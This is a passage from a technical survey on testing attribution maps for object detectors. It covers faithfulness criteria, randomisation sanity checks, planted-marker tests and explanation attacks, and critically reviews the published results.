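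The search can also find regions that raise the detector's score for reasons nobody would accept as an explanation. For example, a combination of patches might happen to raise the score against a black background, and the insertion test would then give that map a high score. TRACE's results on classifiers show a milder form of this effect, where it scores better on the test that matches its objective and worse on the other.

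TRACE's reported success at repairing wrong answers is not fully independent evidence either. Gu and colleagues took image questions that a language model had answered wrongly and showed the model only the regions TRACE selected. The answer became correct in 255 of 270 cases for one model and 288 of 300 for another. This is useful in practice, but the search and the evaluation both depend on how the model answers when it sees the selected regions.

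Results that the method did not optimise provide better evidence. For example, Zhao and Chan used ODAM maps to improve non-maximum suppression (NMS) in crowds. Petsiuk and colleagues planted coloured markers in images as a cause and checked whether the maps highlighted them.

### When the criteria disagree

Even without artefacts or tuning, different tests can rank the same maps differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three criteria from the general literature on explanations. Sufficiency measures how much of a model's score survives when only the selected features remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when those features are gone. The remaining criterion, infidelity, also uses the size of the attributions. It changes the input $x$ by a random amount $I$ and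 compares the change that the attributions $\phi$ predict with the actual change in the score $s$:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a map gives the tap 0.3 and the basin 0.2, and hiding both lowers the score by 0.7. The map predicts a fall of 0.5, so the squared error is 0.04. Doubling the map's values predicts a fall of 1.0 and raises the error to 0.09, but the order of the regions doesn't change, so the deletion and insertion scores stay the same. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three criteria can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

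Shanklin and colleagues argue that the evaluator has to decide which claim about the model a map is meant to support, because the map alone does not settle this. They sort eight criteria by the claim being tested. Insertion is among those that test whether the selected features support the prediction by themselves, while removal tests are among those that test whether the prediction depends on them. A disagreement between the two groups need not mean that either is wrong, or that faithfulness is too vague to measure, which is one reading of the result above. Their case study concerns the reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit, but the argument applies to detectors without much change.

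Someone debugging a detector can often choose between deletion and insertion based on what they need to know. They need a map that does well on D-Deletion to find what to cover up so that a false "pedestrian" disappears, and one that does well on insertion to find what kind of object would trigger the same error elsewhere. The ODExAI benchmark subtracts deletion from insertion, which hides which of the two a map does well on. The two maps of the imaginary dog both score 0 on that combined measure, although each is better for one of these purposes.

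PIEDet takes a different approach and builds the explanation into the detector instead of adding a map afterwards. Because the explanation is part of the detector's computation, it cannot be a mere reconstruction. It can still mislead if other parts of the network bypass it or later layers ignore it, and the same doubt applies to the attention maps of transformer detectors. A built-in explanation would therefore have to pass deletion and insertion tests too.

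## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Deletion and insertion tests can't check an attribution map against a known right answer, because nobody knows which pixels the object detector really used. A map that merely looks plausible is even weaker evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector on photographs. This simple program outlines sharp changes in brightness, without a neural network or training. Its output looked strikingly similar to the maps that several attribution methods produced for a classifier. Someone who expects a bird's outline to matter would find either picture plausible.

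Testers can tell that an attribution map is wrong if they know beforehand what it should show. One test is to destroy what the network has learned and check whether the map changes, as it should if it reflects learned evidence. Another is to train the network to rely on a marker at a known place and check whether the map highlights it.

### Randomising weights and labels

In a weight randomisation test, the tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the attribution maps for the same image before and after. Cascading randomisation does this cumulatively, starting at the output layer and working back through the network. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves the other layers as trained.

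A label randomisation test trains two networks with the same architecture, one on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. Adebayo and colleagues trained their classifiers to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. If the attribution map for a medical scan looks the same whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

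Adebayo and colleagues ran both tests on classifiers. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps did not change no matter how many layers had random weights. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird remained visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the bird stays visible even when the gradient is noise.

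A gradient map can outline objects even when the network's weights are random, because of the network's architecture. For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, and a random filter multiplies each pair of neighbouring pixels by −1 and 0.5, adds the results and sets negative sums to zero. Only the pair spanning the edge gives a positive sum, −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The gradient of the total output is therefore −1 and 0.5 at those two pixels and 0 at the other four, so the gradient map marks the edge exactly.

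A method that fails weight randomisation is useless for debugging, because its maps would look the same whether or not the network had a fault. Passing establishes much less, because a program that drew random noise using the weights as a seed would pass both tests.

### Three detectors with random weights

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They reused the detectors and gradient methods from their earlier DExT study: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, each with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad. They randomised 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the weight variables, starting from the last layers. They made saliency maps for the class and for the box coordinates, using 15 images from COCO.

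They then judged the maps of the fully randomised detectors by eye on six criteria:

| Criterion | What the randomised detector's map should do |
|---|---|
| Edge detection | Not simply outline edges |
| Object of interest | Not highlight that object alone |
| Several objects | Highlight more than one object |
| Texture | Differ in texture from the trained detector's map |
| Artefacts | Contain no checkerboards or sharp parallel lines |
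| Intensity | Have a different range of values before rescaling |

Each of the six criteria adds a point if met and subtracts one if not, and a method that meets at least one gets a bonus point, so the maximum score is 7. A score of 5 means one failed criterion, and a score of 1 means three. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with both versions of integrated gradients but only 1 with both versions of guided backpropagation. SSD's maps behaved like an edge detector, and Faster R-CNN's had checkerboard patterns.

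Some criteria are more informative than others. A map that highlights several objects can't also highlight only one, so a single observation can count for two points. Any gradient method can easily get the point for intensity, because the size of a gradient depends on the size of the weights.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that whether a map can explain a detector depends more on the detector than on the method. The scores support this only in part, since on Faster R-CNN they ranged from 1 to 5 depending on the method. EfficientDet-D0 is also a special case because, as Padmanabhan and colleagues note, it has no ReLU units, and guided backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only at those units. Its perfect score for guided backpropagation is therefore a score for the ordinary gradient, which had already passed when tested on classifiers.

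Padmanabhan and colleagues tested label randomisation on a smaller problem, finding marine debris in sonar images. They trained one SSD on correct labels and another on random classes and noisy box coordinates, until the second reached an mAP of 80% on its own training set. The two models' attribution maps differed in strength and texture, and for some objects, such as a chain, they also highlighted different features. For other objects, only the strength and texture changed, so the researchers suggest running the test class by class. They judged that no attribution method failed the test.

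### Did Faster R-CNN pass or fail?

The paper reports the results of weight randomisation inconsistently. According to its discussion of results, all the methods pass because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the structural similarity of the maps all changed. But according to the captions to the example maps, Faster R-CNN fails, and according to the conclusion, SSD's maps are insensitive to random weights.

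Part of the conflict comes from the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches $P$ and $Q$ with means $m_P$ and $m_Q$, variances $v_P$ and $v_Q$, and covariance $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + 2\,m_P\,m_Q}{\epsilon_1 + m_P^2 + m_Q^2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_2 + 2c}{\epsilon_2 + v_P + v_Q}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small constants. Suppose a patch has the values (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0) in the trained detector's map and (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) in the randomised one. Ignoring the constants, each fraction is 0.96 and the SSIM is 0.92. The two maps may be brightest in quite different parts of the image, but because they share a checkerboard, they count as nearly the same. Padmanabhan and colleagues give this as the reason for the high similarity of guided backpropagation's maps on Faster R-CNN, where the brightest area moved and the grid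 pattern stayed.

It seems better to say that combination fails the test. A pattern that remains when every learned weight is gone comes from the architecture, and a user can't tell how much of the trained detector's map comes from there too. The map may still contain some information about the detector.

The conclusion also claims that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both weight and label randomisation. The experiments don't support this, because SSD was the only detector in the label test.

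### Noise, single objects and intact layers

SSIM can also be too low. Two patches of unrelated noise have near-zero covariance and therefore near-zero SSIM. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this and conclude that the randomisation test favours noisy methods. On classifiers, they found that guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient on this test but clearly better when they covered parts of the image and tracked the classifier's score.

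The same reversal appears on detectors. In the DExT comparison, the two versions of guided backpropagation had the best deletion and insertion ranks of the four methods on Faster R-CNN, but here they have the worst randomisation scores. The two results are compatible because detectors mostly use objects, so a method that outlines objects regardless of the weights will often mark pixels that matter.

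Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely under cascading randomisation. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of still water, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are learned or random. A correct map therefore leaves the water blank before and after randomisation, so the two maps stay somewhat alike. Skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer, have a similar effect. In the classifier ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer remained clearly correlated. These arguments weaken the comparisons with 25% to 75% of the weights randomised more than the one with 100% randomised.

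The choice of images also affects the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the standard tests used images with one central object. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, and the correct map for the trained network highlights it as well, so the maps can match without the method being at fault. Yona and Greenfeld therefore placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. The trained network's maps marked the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

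This objection is probably weaker for detectors, because COCO photographs usually contain several objects and a detector's map should single out one of them. It would still apply to a photograph filled by one person, and with only 15 images, a few such photographs could change the result. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that a test may be too weak to help choose between methods if nearly every method passes it once the images are well chosen.

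There is little evidence for other detector methods. Nguyen and colleagues randomised five layers of YOLOX, both cascading and independently, and published pictures in which G-CAME's maps change. G-CAME's Gaussian mask is centred on the cell that made the prediction, so if the tester keeps explaining the same cell, the mask stays in place whatever the weights are. Petsiuk and colleagues report, without giving figures, that random weights made D-RISE's maps unintelligible. D-RISE works entirely from the detector's output, so it was almost certain to pass this test.

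Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, report a weight randomisation test on 100 detections by DETR. Their region search method, VX-CODE, adds or removes square patches in the order that most affects the detection. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation was −0.028 when the method added patches and −0.014 when it removed them, so the two orders of importance were almost unrelated. The SSIM was 0.144 for adding patches and 0.312 for removing them. The second figure is fairly high for unrelated maps because VX-CODE searches only near the box for smaller objects, which leaves both maps blank over most of the image.

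### Planting a cause

Randomisation can show that an attribution map does not depend on the network, but it cannot show that the map marks the right place. To test that, the tester needs to know what the network relies on, and the simplest way to know is to build in that reliance deliberately.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* describes such a test on a classifier. In the training data, images of one class had a 5-by-5-pixel marker in a corner. The trained network was right 98.0% of the time when the marker was present and 63.0% when it was absent, so it clearly depended on the marker. On marked images, the brightest point fell on the marker 96% of the time in the gradient map and 100% of the time in the Grad-CAM map.

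On clean images, the brightest point still fell in the empty corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. This may be correct, because an empty corner is evidence against the marked class. But a method that always highlighted the corner would have scored 100% on the marked images, so the hit rate on those images is weak evidence on its own. The textbook includes a better control, a network trained without the marker, and that network's maps rarely peaked in the corner.

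Petsiuk and colleagues planted markers in a detector's training data. In every COCO image with a fire hydrant, they put a blue dot on the top left corner of the hydrant's bounding box, and in every image with a stop sign, a yellow dot on the top right corner of the sign's box. They then trained YOLOv3 on these images for 50 epochs. On clean test images, mAP fell by 10.96% for hydrants and 12.69% for stop signs, and the other classes were unaffected. These drops are relative, so a class that had scored 50% would now score about 44%.

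Next, they moved the dots and looked at what went wrong:

- With a blue dot well away from the hydrant, the detector reported a second hydrant on empty background. D-RISE's map for the false detection highlighted the dot.
- The detector also labelled a real hydrant as a bottle. According to the main text, the map put this down to the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top. (The figure's caption blames the dot for both errors.)
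- With the dot inside the hydrant's box instead of on its corner, the predicted box became narrower.
- In an image with a yellow dot, the detector found the real stop sign and also reported a blue sign below it as a stop sign. The map for the false detection highlighted the dot, and the map for the real sign did not.

The maps averaged over all detections of each class also had a bright spot at the corner where the dot had been during training. An engineer who knew nothing about the dots might have noticed the spot.

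The stop sign example is the most convincing because it addresses the objection that an attribution method might find a planted structure simply by highlighting anything conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that conspicuous structures can inflate the scores of attribution methods in this way, and recommends markers that blend into the image. The yellow dot was conspicuous, but equally so for both detections, and only one of the maps highlighted it.

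The experiment is less conclusive about what caused each detection. A drop of 11% to 13% means the detector still recognised most hydrants and stop signs without the dots, so the dot was only one of several cues. When D-RISE's map for the real stop sign left out the dot, Petsiuk and colleagues concluded that the detector hadn't relied on it there. But this assumes the map is correct, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Running the detector again without the dot would have shown whether it relied on the dot. The paper also includes only a few images and no count of how often the maps were right.

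### Gradient methods and the planted marker

Petsiuk and colleagues didn't report the marker test for any gradient method. Yamauchi and colleagues later ran a marker test on DETR with a stronger marker. They placed a square just outside the top right corner of the bounding box of objects from seven classes, including aeroplanes, dogs and buses. About 70% of the training images had the square and a labelled object. The rest showed the same kinds of object without the square or any label, so DETR learned to treat them as background. On test images, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 83.41% with the square and 34.73% without it.

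The square was the same for all seven classes, so DETR could use it to tell that an object counted but not which class it belonged to. A correct map of the whole detection should therefore mark both the square and the object. In the published example, which shows a detected aeroplane, Grad-CAM++ and D-RISE marked only the square, SSGrad-CAM++ marked nearly the whole box, and VX-CODE marked both the square and the aeroplane.

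Yamauchi and colleagues scored the maps with insertion and deletion on 50 detections per class. The table averages their results over the seven classes:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.566 | 0.085 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.713 | 0.019 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.646 | 0.069 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.801 | 0.045 |
| ODAM | 0.485 | 0.094 |
| D-RISE | 0.686 | 0.015 |
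| VX-CODE | 0.867 | 0.036 |

D-RISE and Grad-CAM++, the two methods that marked only the square in the example, have the best deletion scores. Removing the square is enough to destroy the detection, so omitting the object from the map doesn't hurt the deletion score. Insertion needs both the square and the object, and the same two methods fall well behind on that test. Without the planted marker, the deletion scores alone would have given no reason to suspect that the maps were incomplete. VX-CODE's lead on insertion comes partly from its design, as it would for any region search.

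ODAM came last on both measures, despite its strong results on FCOS. This may be partly because of the target scalar, a single class score. The detection depends on evidence that separates "bird" from "bus", which should exclude the square, and on evidence that separates "bird" from "no object", which should include it. A map of one class score could be faithful to that score and still miss one of these.

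Researchers have tested gradient-based class-activation methods on a detector using a planted square, but they scored the results only indirectly. Yamauchi and colleagues don't report how often each map's brightest point fell on the square, which could be calculated because the square's position is known. They also didn't test the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad. For those four methods on detectors, the only evidence from tests with known answers comes from randomisation.

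A method that misses a planted marker on which the detector depends can't be trusted to find other causes. Finding the marker shows only that the method works for a small, compact cause, in a detector retrained for the test, when the tester knows where to look. The method may still miss a diffuse cause such as background texture. An adversarial patch plants a cause without retraining the detector. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) questions whether maps help people who don't know where to look, based on classifiers of medical images with a planted tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some kinds of explanation can reveal an unknown cue, but its example is a toy task with hearts, ovals and a planted stripe. For detectors, the closest evidence that maps can reveal an unknown cue is the bright spot in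 the corner of the averaged D-RISE maps, although the people who noticed the spot had put the dots there themselves.

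## How a small perturbation can change a map

An attack can change an attribution map in two ways. It can change the detection, for instance from "pedestrian" to "pole", so that the map explains a different output. It can also change the map while leaving the detection the same, which is called an explanation attack. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) also describes attacks on classifiers that change the class but not the explanation.

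If a detector still reports the same pedestrian from the same evidence after a perturbation, its attribution map should stay much the same. But if it now reports a pole, an unchanged map would not show what caused the switch, so a stable map is not always a good sign.

An explanation attack alters only the image. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that an attacker who can retrain the network has even more freedom.

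### A score set by the larger of two pixels

Suppose a network's score is the larger of two pixel values. At (1.00, 0.99) the score is 1.00, and only the first pixel affects it under slight changes, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.99, 1.00) the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Each pixel has changed by 0.01, less than 3 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, and the whole map has moved from the first pixel to the second.

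Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem. The first pixel is larger along the whole straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), so it gets the entire score. If the line ends at (0.99, 1.00) instead, the second pixel is larger and gets the entire score.

SmoothGrad's map changes less. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each pixel, the first pixel is larger in about 53% of the noisy copies of (1.00, 0.99). The averaged map is (0.53, 0.47) before the change and (0.47, 0.53) after it.

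### Why a gradient can turn while the score stays level

The same thing can happen in any network built from ReLU units. While no unit switches on or off, the score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. When a unit switches, the gradient can jump, although the score remains continuous. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. The two-pixel score is an example, because it equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and its single unit switches when the pixels are equal.

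For a smooth score $S$, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, approximate the change in the gradient with the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear score has a Hessian of zero, so no perturbation can change its gradient map. The score $S = g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a curved function, shows why tiny changes can matter in a non-linear network. A perturbation $\delta$ produces a relative change of $w^\top\delta\; g''/g'$ in every pixel's gradient. Suppose an image has 150,528 input values, and $w$ has length 1 and weights of equal size. Changing every input value by $\epsilon$ moves $w^\top x$ by $388\epsilon$ if all the changes push it in the same direction, but typically by only about $\epsilon$ if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel.

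This explains how invisible changes can add up, but not how the pattern of a map changes. The gradient of $g(w^\top x)$ always points along $w$, so the perturbation makes the whole map stronger or weaker without changing its relative values. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, count such a map as perfectly stable. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing it, which would remove the difference in scale. The pattern can change only if the network can switch between at least two directions, as in the two-pixel score.

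The simple model also can't explain how the prediction stays the same, because the perturbation that changes its gradient most also changes its score most. In real networks, these can be different perturbations. On 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed a classifier's map most was roughly perpendicular to the one that changed its score most.

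Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turn this into a bound. All the images with exactly the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short walk along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the score. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface, with $n$ for the gradient divided by its length, they prove

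$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the images that stays on the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem covers networks that replace ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a rounded version whose corner gets sharper as $\beta$ increases.

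In the two-pixel example, the images with a score of 1.00 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The path around this corner from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) is 0.02 long. Along it, the gradient turns by 90 degrees, which changes $n$ by 1.41. A smooth surface would need a curvature of at least 1.41 / 0.02, or about 71, to turn this much over the same distance, and a true corner has infinite curvature.

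Replacing the ReLU in the two-pixel score with softplus shows what the factor $\beta$ does:

| Version of the score | Score at both points | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 1.003 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 1.06 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 1.69 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

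Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing maps this way, using softplus for the explanation and keeping ReLU for the prediction. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well. On attacked images, lowering $\beta$ brought back the original map, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed map were much less successful. They also prove that for a one-layer network the method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular noise distribution. It needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50.

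The drawback of smoothing is that the map explains a different function from the network, as the scores in the table show. At $\beta = 1$, that function outputs 1.69 where the network outputs 1.00. The smoothed map is harder to manipulate partly because this function is smoother than the network.

Tang and colleagues doubt that smoothing is enough, arguing that Ghorbani and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus and could still manipulate the maps easily. But Ghorbani and colleagues used softplus only while searching for the perturbation, as a close approximation of ReLU, and then confirmed that the altered images worked on the original network. The protection softplus gives depends on $\beta$.

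The bound gives the furthest the plain gradient could turn, though an attack may turn it less. Dombrowski and colleagues saw smoothing help other methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, but had no proof for those. Curvature has remained the usual explanation for fragile maps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reviews several later studies that link the two, and notes that replacing a network's activation functions can make its predictions worse.

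### What explanation attacks have done to classifiers

Ghorbani and colleagues began this line of research by attacking attribution methods on 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet classified correctly. The methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation and compares an image with a reference image. No colour value changed by more than 8 out of 255, the predicted class never changed, and the confidence changed little.

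Random noise of that size disturbed the maps. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average. The attacks changed the maps considerably more, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one image of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

Noise changed the maps less than the result suggests. A thousand pixels make up only 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so small local changes can push many pixels out of the top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues noticed that noise left the overall shape of the maps much the same. The attacks moved that shape, especially the attack designed to shift the map's centre of mass (the average pixel position, weighted by importance).

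Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what the new map looks like. For each of six attribution methods, they altered 100 ImageNet images so that the classifier VGG-16 produced the map of a different, randomly chosen image. A photograph of a dog got the map of a cat, and another photograph got a map of a written sentence. The predicted classes all stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Results on three other classifiers were comparable.

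*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites these two studies to support the claim that small perturbations can change gradient-based maps, including Grad-CAM, by an arbitrarily large amount. The claim goes beyond the studies' experiments, neither of which attacked Grad-CAM. The change also can't be arbitrarily large once the maps have been scaled to the same total, because the difference between two such maps is bounded.

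Both attacks needed the network's gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, altered ImageNet maps using only the classifier's predictions and the maps themselves, in a single step. Their attack mixes faint features of another class into the image. They tested it on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B16, a transformer classifier, and compared it with random noise of similar strength. These are the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images:

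| Classifier and strength of the change | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weakest | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, moderate | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.18 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B16, weakest | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B16, moderate | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.27 | 0.68 |

The map change is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the total of the original map. The two-pixel example scores 200%, since one pixel loses 1 and the other gains 1. But a map that doubles in strength scores 100%, so part of these figures may reflect changes in a map's overall strength rather than its pattern.

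The attack clearly outperforms noise on the transformer. The evidence on ResNet-18 is much weaker than Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method significantly outperforms the baseline would suggest. In all ten settings that altered the fewest features, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did. The attack also changed the confidence more than noise did in every row of the table.

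Pesce and colleagues observed that ViT-B16's predictions were steadier than ResNet-18's, but its maps were less steady. If this holds for detectors, a detector that resists attacks on its detections may still have unreliable maps. The experiments described so far did not include attacks on a detector's maps, and whole-image attacks on detectors usually target the detections.

### Does a changed map mean that the method is broken?

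Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a changed map does not mean the attribution method has failed. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one image, and the attack produces a new image where that sensitivity is different. Because the map is accurate for both images, they attribute the change to the network's fragility.

The two-pixel example gives them limited support. At (0.99, 1.00), a slight change to the second pixel changes the score, while a slight change to the first does not. Both maps represent local sensitivity exactly.

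However, people usually read a map as showing which parts of the image the score depends on, and both maps are wrong for that purpose. At (1.00, 0.99), the map gives all the credit to the first pixel, yet blacking out that pixel lowers the score only to 0.99, because the second pixel alone is enough for nearly the full score. The map was already misleading before the attack, which only exposed this by making it misleading in a different way.

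A map made with masks avoids this. With both pixels visible the score is 1.00, with only the first 1.00, with only the second 0.99, and with neither 0. Adding up the scores of the masks in which each pixel is visible, as D-RISE does, gives (2.00, 1.99). After the change it gives (1.99, 2.00). The network's response to large changes hardly moved, so a method that measures that response hardly moved either. (Masking methods have weaknesses of their own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes networks trained to behave innocently on the artificial inputs that such methods use.)

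So the dispute is partly about what the map is for. The gradient is the right tool for finding which slight change would alter the score, which is what an attacker wants to know, but it is a poor guide to which object the detector relies on. Covering parts of the attacked image would help to show whether the classifier relies on the region the map highlights. If covering the cloud leaves the "trailer truck" score intact and covering the truck destroys it, the map no longer shows what the classifier relies on, even though the gradient is correct. If covering the cloud destroys the score, the classifier has started to rely on the cloud.

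This check matters most for the attack by Pesce and colleagues, because it inserts real features of another class. If a map highlights those features, the classifier may have responded to them.

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) take Ghorbani and colleagues' point further. They argue that existing robustness tests mostly measure the network's weaknesses, because they count two images as similar if their pixels are close, even if the network responds to them differently. For one image, they found that the classifier misclassified about half of the copies with uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% of those with noise of up to 0.06. A test that compared maps across all these copies would count map changes caused by changed predictions as failures of the attribution method.

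Their alternative counts an altered image $\tilde x$ as similar to $x$ only if the logit $F_y$ of the predicted class is also close:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2\le\rho$$

A method is robust if its maps differ little, on average, over such images. Restricting the test to these images is a sensible way to exclude changed predictions, but it doesn't separate the method from the network, which is what Kiourti and colleagues want. The two points in the two-pixel example have the same score, so they count as similar however small $\delta$ is. Their gradient maps are still completely different, because a network can give two points the same score and behave differently around each. Kiourti and colleagues also chose a large $\delta$ in their experiments, which brings the test closer to the older rule that only the predicted class has to stay the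 same.

### Robustness for a matched detection

For classifiers, a common measure is max-sensitivity, the largest change in a map under perturbations up to a given size. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) first scales the maps to the same length, then tries 50 random perturbations and keeps the largest change. Random trials can miss the worst perturbation by a wide margin, as the factor of 388 in the simple model suggests, so the result is a lower limit on the change an attacker could cause.

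A detector also needs a rule for which detection to follow. Suppose detection $d$ in image $x$ has class $c$, box $b$ and score $s$, and let $d_\delta$, with class $c_\delta$, box $b_\delta$ and score $s_\delta$, be its counterpart in the altered image. With $M$ for the attribution map and $D$ for a measure of how different two maps are, the definition becomes

$$R(x,d)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(M(x,d),\,M(x+\delta,d_\delta)\big)$$

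$$\text{subject to}\quad c_\delta=c,\quad \mathrm{IoU}(b_\delta,b)\ge\gamma,\quad |s_\delta-s|\le\eta$$

A low $R$ means a robust map. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a perturbation counts if it lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.88 and the new box has an IoU of 0.95 with the original. A perturbation that lowers the score to 0.55 does not count, because the detector has lost evidence and the map should change. The limit on the score comes from Tang and colleagues, who apply a similar tolerance to classifiers. A stricter version would require every detection in the image to keep its match, since a user might notice if a nearby car disappeared.

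$R$ is defined only for detections that are still matched after the attack. If 20 of 100 remain matched, the average $R$ describes those 20, which are probably the easiest objects in the set. A comparison between two detectors therefore needs to report the share of matched detections alongside $R$.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can change a map even when every underlying gradient is stable, because a small perturbation can change which of several overlapping candidates it keeps. If two candidates for the same pedestrian score 0.90 and 0.89, and a perturbation changes those scores to 0.89 and 0.90, NMS keeps the second candidate instead of the first. The user still sees a score of 0.90, but the map is computed for a different candidate.

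Computing the map twice for the altered image, once for the original candidate and once for the matched detection, shows whether the map changed because the detector switched candidates. If only the matched detection's map changed, the switch is the cause. This test works for detectors with fixed candidates, such as SSD and RetinaNet, but not for Faster R-CNN, whose proposals move. D-RISE is less affected by the switch because it defines its target by class and box and matches any candidate that fits.

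A low $R$ doesn't make a map faithful, either. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) measured max-sensitivity on 184 images for a classifier that recognises AI-generated pictures. Three gradient methods scored between 0.91 and 1.09, while control maps that ignored the image scored 0, the best possible result. *AtomEx* (2026) compares explanations of transformer classifiers only where the perturbation leaves the predicted class unchanged. Attention rollout was one of the most stable methods under noise in that comparison, even though it produces the same map whichever class it is meant to explain.

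A map that only filled in the predicted box would get a nearly perfect $R$ on a detector, because the match already requires the box to stay in place. G-CAME's Gaussian mask gives it some of the same advantage. Robustness is worth comparing only between methods that have already done reasonably well on deletion, insertion and randomisation tests.

### Kept, altered, vanished and invented detections

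The definition of $R$ applies to detections that the attack leaves in place. An attack can also alter a detection, make it vanish or invent a new one, and the available maps differ:

| Outcome | What a map can explain | Methods that can make one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The matched detection | All |
| Altered | The new answer, or the old class and box | All for the new answer; for the old one, methods that can use a candidate or a target the user supplies |
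| Vanished | A candidate below the threshold, or a target the user supplies | Gradient, class-activation and attention methods with access to the candidates; D-RISE and region search |
| Invented | The false detection | All, but the clean image has no matching detection |

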